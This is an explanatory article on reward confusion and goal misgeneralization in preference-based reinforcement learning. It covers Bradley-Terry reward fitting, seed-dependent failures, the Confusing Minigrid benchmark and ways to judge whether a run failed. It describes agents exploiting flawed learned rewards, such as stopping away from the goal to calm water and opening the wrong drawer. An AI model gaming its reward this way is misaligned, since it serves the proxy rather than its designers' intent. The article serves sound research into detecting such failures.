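# Failure rates of learned reward functions across random seeds

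## Why the same training procedure can learn different goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by scoring its actions and adjusting it to increase its total score. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good one. Most people can recognise a clean table, but to train a robot to clean one, a designer would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a slightly wrong formula can produce a robot that is good at the wrong task. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns a reward function from judgements of which of two behaviours is better, then trains the agent on that function.

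The training procedure makes random choices at several points, and a number called the seed fixes those choices for each run. Researchers repeat runs under several seeds to see how much the outcome varies. Often the outcomes differ only in degree, but when a misleading feature accompanies the intended goal in the data, two runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents that pursue different goals. The failure rate is the share of seeds whose runs go wrong, for one algorithm on one task. It can be anywhere from zero to one because of how the procedure turns comparisons into a reward.

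### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that much later work follows. An agent acts in the environment, and the program records the sequence of observations and actions, called a rollout. The program then picks pairs of rollouts, or of short segments from them, and a person marks the better one of each pair or marks the two as equally good. In these experiments the segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and an average comparison took three to five seconds. A neural network fits a reward function to the judgements, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximize this learned reward.

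Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in a loop, so the agent kept supplying new rollouts to compare as it improved. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the offline version, in which the network learns a reward from rollouts collected beforehand and an agent then trains on that reward. Experimenters often replace the human judge with a program that prefers whichever rollout collects more of the true reward, the function the designer intends. This is artificial, but it lets them score the trained agent by the same function.

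The fitting step relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual formula contains exponentials because it writes each strength as the exponential of a score, which lets the score be any number, positive or negative. When the items are rollouts, the score is the total reward.

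$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)}, \qquad \hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two rollouts, and $o_t^A$ and $a_t^A$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of rollout $A$. The learned reward is $\hat r$, where the hat marks an estimate, and $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$ are its totals over all the steps of $A$ and $B$. The expression $A \succ B$ means the judge prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\hat P$ is the probability of that preference computed from the learned reward. $\hat P$ depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.88 when the total for $A$ is 2 higher, and 0.99 when it is 5 higher.

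Training then looks for the reward function with the lowest cross-entropy loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the judgements that people actually made:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu) \in D} \left[ \mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A) \right]$$

$D$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The label $\mu$ consists of two numbers, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$, where $\mu_A$ is 1 if the judge preferred $A$, 0 if the judge preferred $B$ and 0.5 for a tie. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the learned reward gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if it gave that choice 0.12. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable.

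The loss depends on the learned reward only through the differences in total reward between the rollouts in $D$, so two reward functions with the same differences on those pairs have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Some disagreements are harmless. For example, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, and Christiano and colleagues rescale their rewards to an average of zero. Other disagreements can matter a good deal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the designer fits the reward function to compare rollouts but then uses it to train an agent. The agent may seek high reward in situations that no labelled pair covered.

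### Two features that usually agree

Chen and colleagues describe the harmful case using two features of the agent's situation, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The true reward depends on $z_1$ but not on $z_2$. Because the two are highly correlated in the training data, a network may learn a reward that depends on $z_2$. In that case, $z_2$ is a spurious feature, and the learned reward's dependence on it is reward confusion. Other papers use the terms "causal confusion" or "reward misidentification".

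*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the judge always prefers the large one. A reward function that responds to redness makes no errors on this data, but it may favour a small red box over a large blue one. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues note, and none of these bits distinguishes a preference for large boxes from a preference for red ones.

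A perfect correlation like this is the extreme case. More often the data contain a few exceptions, and the number of exceptions matters. In an invented example, a robot should put a cup on a shelf, and its arm usually brushes a lamp switch beside the shelf as it sets the cup down. Let $z_1$ be 1 if the cup ends on the shelf and $z_2$ be 1 if the lamp ends up lit, with each 0 otherwise. The true reward is $z_1$. The designer has 20 rollouts, which make 190 pairs: nine with the cup on the shelf and the lamp lit, nine with neither, one with the cup but no light, and one with the light but no cup. Suppose the learned reward has the form $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, given once at the end of each rollout, where training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

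| Pair of rollouts (invented data) | Pairs | Better by $z_1$ | Better by $z_2$ | Difference in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and light against neither | 81 | Cup and light | Cup and light | $w_1 + w_2$ |
| Same outcome in both | 72 | Tie | Tie | 0 |
| Same for the cup, light in only one | 18 | Tie | The one with light | $w_2$ |
| Same for the light, cup in only one | 18 | The one with the cup | Tie | $w_1$ |
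| Cup without light against light without cup | 1 | Cup | Light | $w_1 - w_2$ |

The two features rank the rollouts differently on 37 pairs, shown in the last three rows of the table. On the other 153, the difference in reward is either zero or $w_1 + w_2$, so those pairs constrain only the sum of the weights. Reward functions that assign 4 to the cup and 0 to the light, 0 to the cup and 4 to the light, or 2 to each all have exactly the same loss on these 153 pairs, so labelling more pairs of this kind does not help distinguish between them.

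With all 190 labels, training would recover the intended reward, since the 18 ties in the third row push $w_2$ towards zero. But labels cost money, so designers collect only a sample. If the designer draws ten of the 190 pairs at random, the chance of missing all 37 informative ones is about 11 percent. Even an informative pair that is drawn has limited influence. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, which under their formula caps the loss from any one contradicted preference at about 3. A learned reward can therefore contradict a few labels as if they were the judge's mistakes.

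If the ten pairs do miss the informative ones, the loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. If training starts from $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -0.3$ and stops when the sum reaches 4, the learned reward is 2.4 for the cup and 1.6 for the light. Swapping the two starting weights, with nothing else changed, gives 1.6 for the cup and 2.4 for the light. Both rewards fit the labels equally well, but a robot with time for only one of the two actions would shelve the cup under the first and press the switch under the second.

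A real reward network has far more weights and no separate weight for each feature, and one feature may be much easier to compute than the other. The example simplifies the mechanism and does not model any particular experiment.

### What a seed controls

Besides the starting weights, a seed can fix the order in which training goes through the labelled pairs, usually in small batches, so that the informative pairs arrive early under one seed and late under another. Unless the experimenter freezes the data set beforehand, the seed also determines which rollouts and pairs the designer draws, and therefore how many informative pairs there are. Once the agent starts to train, the seed controls its exploration, the partly random actions through which it discovers what earns reward.

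In a loop like that of Christiano and colleagues, the agent's early exploration produces the next rollouts for comparison, so chance in exploration can change the learned reward. In the offline version of the method, the reward is final before exploration begins. Exploration therefore cannot cause the reward to be confused, though chance can still affect whether the agent finds out how to exploit a confused reward.

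"Differing only in the seed" can therefore mean different things in different experiments. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the seeds at two stages of training reward models that score text. One seed set the language model's starting weights and the sample of text used in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Another governed the later fitting to preference data. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than models that shared one.

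### Underspecification

The cup example is a case of what machine learning researchers call underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data (data from the same source that the pipeline did not train on). If the pipeline selects for held-out performance alone, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary. Earlier work, which they cite, had made similar observations, but they defined the problem for whole pipelines and showed that it occurs in several fields.

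One of their illustrations is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this growth rate, so a disease that spreads fast with a short infectious period fits them as well as one that spreads slowly with a long infectious period. Yet the two fits can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which one the fitting procedure finds depends on the starting value of $D$. In the cup example, the agreeing pairs likewise determine only $w_1 + w_2$.

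D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

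Another of their experiments is closer to reward confusion. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, using five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the team tested whether the models treated professions as male or female, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. How much a model relied on gender associations as a shortcut depended on its seeds, and was difficult to detect from the ordinary test score.

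Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, 25 mid-sized reward models averaged 69.3 percent accuracy on held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. This disagreement alone doesn't establish reward confusion, since small differences between models can change which of two nearly equal summaries ranks first. It does show that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can favour different summaries.

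D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the spurious feature improves prediction on the training data. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so the best predictor on that data had to use them. A structural failure should recur under every seed. In the cup example, the judge follows $z_1$ alone and the network can observe $z_1$, so the lamp adds no information. A failure in that case comes from underspecification and can appear under some seeds but not others.

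### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn an unintended goal when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can happen even when the agent received correct feedback throughout training.

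In reward confusion, the fault arises earlier, in the learned reward itself. It rewards the spurious feature, so an agent that maximises it perfectly will do the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They note that work on goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is present during training, while an agent that learns from preferences trains on an estimate. In the cup example, a confused reward function rewards the light, whereas a misgeneralizing agent is rewarded for the cup but heads for the switch anyway.

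A single run can contain both faults. Watching the agent press the switch does not show which one caused the behavior, or whether the reinforcement learning went badly instead. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) therefore recommends examining the reward function directly.

The two problems do share some arithmetic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level proxy-distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there can cost the agent true reward. Such levels play the same role for the agent as the 37 informative pairs play for the reward function. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss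 is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can stop at this agent. A small share of distinguishing levels can still help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of training levels.

Ambiguous training data do not guarantee that different seeds will learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, and they suggest that moving right was easier to learn than finding the coin. If one goal is much easier than the other, nearly every seed may learn it. According to Shah and colleagues, which of two equally good models emerges depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in lean towards some solutions) and on random effects such as the starting weights.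 Theory gives little help in predicting the balance between these influences for a given algorithm and task, so experimenters have to count how many seeds learn each goal. Chen and colleagues measured the share of seeds in which each algorithm's learned reward favoured the spurious goal, and they considered this measure decisive for the algorithms they compared.

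## Building a test that separates the intended goal from the spurious one

To count the seeds on which a reward function learns the wrong goal, an experimenter needs a task where the wrong goal produces visibly different results from the right one. Researchers often evaluate reward learning on benchmarks made for ordinary reinforcement learning, such as Atari games or robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Chen and colleagues write that these benchmarks cannot easily test for reward confusion. They say little about why, but other work on benchmarks gives reasons.

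### Why a confused reward can score well

A robot arm that should pick large boxes but has learned to pick red ones will still pass a test in which the large boxes are also the red ones. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) raised this problem for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. Researchers commonly tested such agents in effectively the same setting as the demonstrations. The goals were often trivial too. In most MuJoCo tasks from Gym, a popular collection of environments, the robot only has to run forward.

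On some benchmarks the reward hardly matters. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained agents on D4RL, a set of benchmarks made up of recorded behaviour, after replacing every reward with zero or with the average reward. On recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents trained with the true reward scored 468, compared with 511 for the constant average, 493 for zeros and −286 for random behaviour. Many algorithms that learn from recordings largely copy the recorded behaviour, and copying an expert works whatever the reward is. The reward did matter on a maze task whose recordings showed trips to many different places. Agents there scored 135 with the true reward and about 30 to 35 with the constant average or zeros.

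An agent that learns by acting, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, has no recorded actions to copy, but its score can mislead for another reason. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) found in *DERAIL* that some implementations of imitation learning favour long episodes and others short ones, whatever the task. Each does well when its bias happens to suit the goal. For instance, if an episode ends when the robot falls over, a reward of 1 at every step is enough to teach it to stay upright.

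Standard tasks can expose reward confusion, as Tien and colleagues found in a common simulated-arm task. But a low score on a complex benchmark can have many causes. Freire and colleagues recommend adding small diagnostic tasks that each test one thing and run fast enough to repeat many times.

A diagnostic task for reward confusion needs a known true reward, a known spurious feature so that there is a specific wrong goal to look for, and situations in which the two conflict. One of Freire and colleagues' tasks has no spurious feature. The agent must reach the centre of a grid, and it observes its coordinates together with 20 random numbers. A network may overfit to the random numbers, but they are unrelated to the goal, so there is no alternative goal to learn.

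The MAGICAL benchmark comes closer, since it has separate test versions that each change one aspect of a task, such as the colours of the blocks. However, Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations to rule out obvious misreadings of the task, such as treating colour as relevant when it isn't, and measuring reward confusion requires demonstrations that leave a misreading possible.

### The six tasks of Confusing Minigrid

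Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, on Minigrid, a library of two-dimensional grid worlds. According to *Minigrid & Miniworld*, the library's minimal design lets researchers develop new environments quickly. The agent observes its own position and direction, along with the type, position and colour of special cells such as goals, lava and doors.

| Task | Intended goal | Spurious cue | When the two disagree | Comparisons |
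|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal cell | Calm water | The agent stops elsewhere | 300 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Reach the goal cell past obstacles that appear at random | Calm water | The agent stops elsewhere | 300 |
| Lava | Reach the goal cell through a gap in a row of lava | Calm water | The agent stops elsewhere | 300 |
| Lava-Position | Reach a goal cell that can move, past the lava | The goal's usual position | The goal is somewhere else | 600 |
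| Go to Door | Stand next to the goal door, one of four | The upper wall | The goal door is in another wall | 600 |
| Fetch | Pick up a key | Yellow | The key is another colour | 300 |

In Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stays in one place. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm at the end, so calm water predicts success in those rollouts. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The training and test environments are the same, because an agent that maximises a reward for calm water can separate calm water from success through its own behaviour, by stopping away from the goal.

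The obstacles in Dynamic Obstacles make confusion less likely. They sometimes block the agent at a random cell while it is collecting rollouts. This produces calm water away from the goal, which gives the reward network a chance to learn that the water is irrelevant. In Lava, the agent receives a reward of −1 for standing on a lava cell. Chen and colleagues wanted to see whether negative rewards affect the confusion, and whether a confused agent would at least stay off the lava.

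In Lava-Position, Go to Door and Fetch, which have no water, the goal follows a misleading pattern in 90 percent of training configurations. In those configurations, Lava-Position has the goal in one particular cell, Go to Door has the goal door in the upper wall, and Fetch has a yellow key and another object that is not yellow. The test versions remove the pattern. For example, the goal door can be in any wall, and keys and other objects are equally likely to be any colour.

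### The recipe for the data

Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward until it reached expert level, saving its policy (its rule for choosing actions) along the way. They then produced rollouts by running three of the saved policies: one almost random, one expert and one in between. Tien and colleagues instead produced rollouts of varying quality by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's behaviour, which worked at least as well as using saved policies.

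A program labels pairs of rollouts by their true reward, with ties allowed and little noise. Each algorithm gets 300 comparisons on the four easier tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, uses some of these comparisons to sort rollouts. Once the reward is fitted, a new agent trains on it for 500,000 environment steps. For the tasks with the simplest observations, the whole process takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card, so 25 seeds would take about 63 hours.

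The recipe also limits failed rollouts, those with a return of 5 or less, to at most 10 percent of the data. For comparison, a good agent gets a return above 10 on the easier tasks. Chen and colleagues justify the limit as realistic, because where failures have serious consequences, people will mostly have recordings of things going well.

The cap also makes confusion more likely, because the rollouts that best expose a spurious feature are mostly failures. In the water tasks, these are rollouts in which the agent stands still away from the goal, with calm water and a low return. Suppose each of the three policies supplied a third of the rollouts and only the near-random one scored low. Without a cap, about 167 of 300 randomly drawn comparisons would include at least one low-return rollout. With the cap, about 57 would, and only some of those would show an agent standing still in the wrong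 place. The cap also reduces the number of corresponding failures in Lava-Position, where the agent heads for the usual cell although the goal is elsewhere.

### How strong the correlation should be

Perfectly correlating the intended goal with the spurious one in training is a good way to study a learner's inductive biases, since nothing in the data favours either goal. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. But it is hard to call this an error, because the training never distinguished colour from shape.

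An imperfect correlation between the intended and spurious goals is better for comparing algorithms. The data then include exceptions that show which goal is intended, so a failed run means that the algorithm didn't make enough use of them. The test can also measure the benefit of letting an algorithm choose its own comparisons, because there are exceptions for it to find. However, the designer has to decide how many exceptions to include, and the failure rate can depend heavily on that decision.

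The share of training levels that must separate the intended goal from the spurious one to prevent misgeneralization can vary widely between tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the true reward to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and agents learned to go for the cheese even when it was away from the dish in only 1 percent of levels. With the same training method, an experimenter who used 1 percent exceptions would have found misgeneralization in the corner task and very little in the dish task.

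The kind of variation also matters. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with 10 seeds, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept relying on location until the goal could appear in quite a large region.

The 10 percent of exceptions in Lava-Position, Go to Door and Fetch is high next to these figures, but a reward network has only its labelled comparisons to learn from, while an agent that trains on the true reward can encounter new levels throughout training. On Lava-Position, the standard method's data set covered 538 different rollouts. If one in ten had an unusual goal position, the network was trained on about 54 such rollouts.

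The failure rate also depends on the number of comparisons. When Chen and colleagues gave the standard method 900 comparisons instead of the usual 300, some runs still failed. The spread between seeds fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500 comparisons. A failure rate therefore describes an algorithm on a particular task, with a particular correlation and amount of data. Reporting it for several correlation strengths is much more informative than reporting it for one.

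### An extra observation or a changed environment

The water tasks use the same environment for training and testing, so the designer doesn't have to guess which changes an agent will meet later. Optimising a confused reward was also enough to expose it in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. The weakness of this design is that the agent has to discover the exploit. Standing still is easy to discover, but a confused reward might go unnoticed if exploiting it required a difficult manoeuvre.

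A changed environment, as in Go to Door, makes the two goals conflict whether or not the agent would have found such a conflict itself. It also lets the designer alter one cue at a time and see which one the reward depends on. However, it can introduce the other fault, goal misgeneralization. If the agent also trains where the goal door is nearly always in the upper wall, it may learn to head for that wall even under a correct reward. The designer can avoid this by training the agent where the pattern is absent, or by testing the learned reward directly.

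### Who provides the labels

Labels from a program are cheap and repeatable, which matters when every seed needs its own run. If the program computes them from the true reward, they also rule out biased labels as the cause of a failure. A human judge may be swayed by the spurious feature, and a network that accurately fits those judgements will then learn the wrong goal even if the algorithm works correctly.

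The case for human labels is that people make mistakes that a program doesn't. Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences can make reward confusion worse, so failure rates measured with nearly noiseless labels may be too low for real use. Shin and colleagues compared algorithms using computed labels, then asked six people to teach an agent where to go in a maze. The best result with human labels was 122.6, against 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward. This suggests that people can do the labelling on a simple task, though the study did not test whether human labels would produce more confused rewards than computed ones.

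### The limits of a planted confound

The designer planted the calm water and the yellow keys as confounds so that some networks would rely on them. Because the confounds are deliberate, the designer knows what the wrong goal is, can make the correlation stronger or weaker, and can run the same task without the cue to see how many seeds fail for other reasons.

Planting a misleading feature can't show how often such features occur on their own. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their goal misgeneralization examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The same applies to Confusing Minigrid. If half the seeds fail on a task, the experimenter has learned how often this algorithm learns to follow this cue, at this strength, instead of the goal. The chance that a robot trained on ordinary preference data goes wrong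 also depends on how many misleading features that data contains, and on whether they ever stop matching the goal.

Naturally occurring cases, such as those in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, are better evidence that the problem is real. Shah and colleagues describe an agent, developed by another team, that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It also followed a partner that took the wrong order, even as it lost points. But in a natural case, someone has to identify the spurious feature afterwards, and people are more likely to look for one when an agent has visibly failed, so a collection of such cases doesn't show how often the problem occurs either.

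Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic study, in which researchers would vary features at test time that stayed fixed during training and count what fraction cause the agent to pursue the wrong goal. To do the same for learned rewards, researchers would choose the features without knowing in advance which ones cause the network to make errors, and would include the harmless ones when calculating the fraction.

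## Deciding whether a single run has failed

Reporting a failure rate requires a rule for deciding whether each run has failed. One rule sets a threshold on the true reward that the final agent collects. Another tests the learned reward on pairs of rollouts in which the spurious feature favors the worse rollout. A third, which takes more compute, involves training a reference agent on the true reward and scoring both agents under both reward functions. These rules can classify the same run differently, because either reward learning or agent training can fail.

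### A threshold on the true return

In an ablation study, Chen and colleagues removed parts of IMPEC to see which ones mattered, and counted a run as failed if the final agent's average return was 10 or less. By this threshold, between 2 and 6 of 25 seeds failed, depending on the variant. Applying the threshold takes almost no extra work, since experimenters measure the return anyway.

Elsewhere, though, the paper describes a failure as a reward function that has learned to optimise for the spurious goal. A low return is a sign of this but does not prove it.

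Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a reward by the agent trained on it can reject a good reward if the agent's training fails, and accept a bad reward that happens to produce good behaviour in the test environment. They illustrate the second error with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, so nothing looks wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C instead of B.

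The threshold also has to suit the task. In Chen and colleagues' main results, IMPEC averaged 18.13 on Empty and 17.65 on Lava, so a threshold of 10 is well below good performance on those tasks. On Go to Door, no algorithm averaged more than 1.68, so every run would count as a failure at that threshold. On Fetch, the standard method averaged 10.60 with a standard deviation of 2.85, so the threshold falls in the middle of the runs and moving it slightly could change the number of failures.

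One solution is to train an agent on the true reward and set the threshold as a fraction of its return. This also shows whether the task is learnable. If an agent with the true reward scored below 2 on Go to Door, the low returns there would be no evidence against the learned rewards.

A return or success rate also leaves out what the agent did when it failed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned reward model that scores camera images. The robot's success rate started at 17.2 percent and rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer started at 14.1 percent and rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6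 points. Both average success rates would have passed a threshold of 25 percent.

### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor test

An experimenter can also test the learned reward before any agent trains on it, for example by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. However, a reward can score well on these and still produce bad behaviour. Tien and colleagues found that rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data, which had an accuracy of 0.985. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied robots that search for actions with a high learned reward. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76 percent, even though the learned rewards' accuracy on held-out labels was between 0.75 and 0.97.

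Luo and colleagues show how a good overall figure can hide the failures that matter. They measured how well Robometer separates successes from failures by the AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure:

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}$$

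Here $A_{S,F}$ is the AUROC of successes against all failures, $A_{S,W}$ against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and $A_{S,N}$ against all other failures. The weight $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Before training, $A_{S,F}$ was 0.850, but $A_{S,W}$ was only 0.539. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17 percent of failures, so $A_{S,N}$ must have been about 0.91. The overall AUROC was high because most failures were attempts that made little progress, and Robometer scored those low.

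In preference learning, a reward that follows only a spurious feature can reach an accuracy of about 0.95 on held-out comparisons if that feature agrees with the intended goal in 95 percent of them. An experimenter therefore needs to look separately at the comparisons where the feature and the goal disagree.

### Testing the reward on swapped pairs

In a swapped pair, one rollout is better by the true reward and the other by the spurious feature. For the water tasks in Confusing Minigrid, one rollout could reach the goal on its last step while the water is still rippling, and the other could stop elsewhere with the water calm. Swapped-pair accuracy is the share of such pairs in which the learned reward gives the higher total to the truly better rollout.

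In the earlier cup example, the two rollouts of a swapped pair differ in learned reward by $w_1 - w_2$, the cup's weight minus the lamp's, so the learned reward is right exactly when the cup has the larger weight. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore either 0 or 1, unless the two weights are equal. In a real network, the strength of each feature varies between rollouts, so accuracies between 0 and 1 are possible.

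When the intended and spurious features conflict, an accuracy near 1 means that the learned reward ranks pairs by the intended feature, and an accuracy near 0 means that it ranks them by the spurious one. A reward with no information about either feature would get about half the pairs right, so an accuracy of 0.05 is strong evidence that the reward has learned the wrong goal.

An accuracy near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The reward may have learned nothing useful, in which case its accuracy on ordinary pairs should also be near 0.5. If it does well on ordinary pairs, it may be responding to both features, with each one determining its preference about half the time. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a case like this, using data in which the type of prompt fully determined the objective behind the preferences. Three reward models were highly accurate on new examples that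 kept this pattern, but their accuracy fell to just below 55 percent on examples that broke it.

An average near 0.5 over several seeds may also arise because half the seeds learned the intended goal and half learned the spurious one. Distinguishing this from a set of seeds that all scored 0.5 requires the individual scores.

### Swapped colours and stated reasons

Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy on swapped pairs using ManiSkill, a simulator for robot arms. Each scene contains two cubes, and the robot should handle the larger one. In the training data, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in the Push and Place tasks. Colour therefore predicts every preference in training, but the test pairs have the colours swapped.

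In the version with camera images, each task had 500 comparisons. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on Pick alone scored 0.833 on ordinary pairs and 0.167 on swapped ones. These scores add up to 1, as expected from a reward that follows colour alone, since swapping the colours would reverse all its answers. Accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.053 on Pull, but only from 1.000 to 0.610 on Push, so the same kind of confound can affect one task much more than another.

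Hwang and colleagues' own method, ReCouPLe, asks for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". It has several steps:

1. A trainable network turns each rollout into a list of numbers, the vector $\phi$. A language model whose weights stay fixed does the same for the task description, giving $\theta$, and for the reason, giving $\psi$.
2. The reward for the rollout is the inner product $\phi \cdot \theta$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
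3. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

4. The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$. Training requires $r_\parallel$ to predict the preference without help from $r_\perp$.
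5. In the variant called ReCouPLe-EC, training also penalises the squared difference in $r_\perp$ between the two rollouts. Whatever has nothing to do with the stated reason should then contribute nothing to the preference.

As an invented example, let the reason be the vector (1, 0) and the task (1, 1). If the preferred rollout is (3, 2) and the other is (1, 0), their rewards are 5 and 1. The rewards differ by 4, of which 2 comes from the part along the reason and 2 from the remainder. The penalty on the remainder is $2^2 = 4$, and training pushes this penalty toward zero.

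A second variant, ReCouPLe-IC, is less strict. It allows the remainder to differ between rollouts but encourages the part along the reason to differ more. Both variants also limit the share of the reward that can come from $r_\parallel$, so that the remainder does not disappear.

The projection alone doesn't guarantee that the part along the reason represents size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could encode redness there instead. Training on Pick and Push together makes this harder, because the tasks share a reason but have reversed colours. A standard model trained on both tasks still scored 0.167 on swapped Pick pairs, probably because it could learn to favour red in one task and blue in the other.

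ReCouPLe-EC, trained on the same two tasks, scored 0.980 on ordinary Pick pairs and 0.707 on swapped ones. Training on all four tasks raised its score on swapped Pick pairs to 0.960. ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.433 in the two-task setting, so the benefit of asking for reasons depended on the variant. But when Hwang and colleagues used background colour as the spurious feature in two other robot tasks, ReCouPLe-IC scored higher than ReCouPLe-EC in both, with 0.793 against 0.713 in one and 0.900 against 0.760 in the other.

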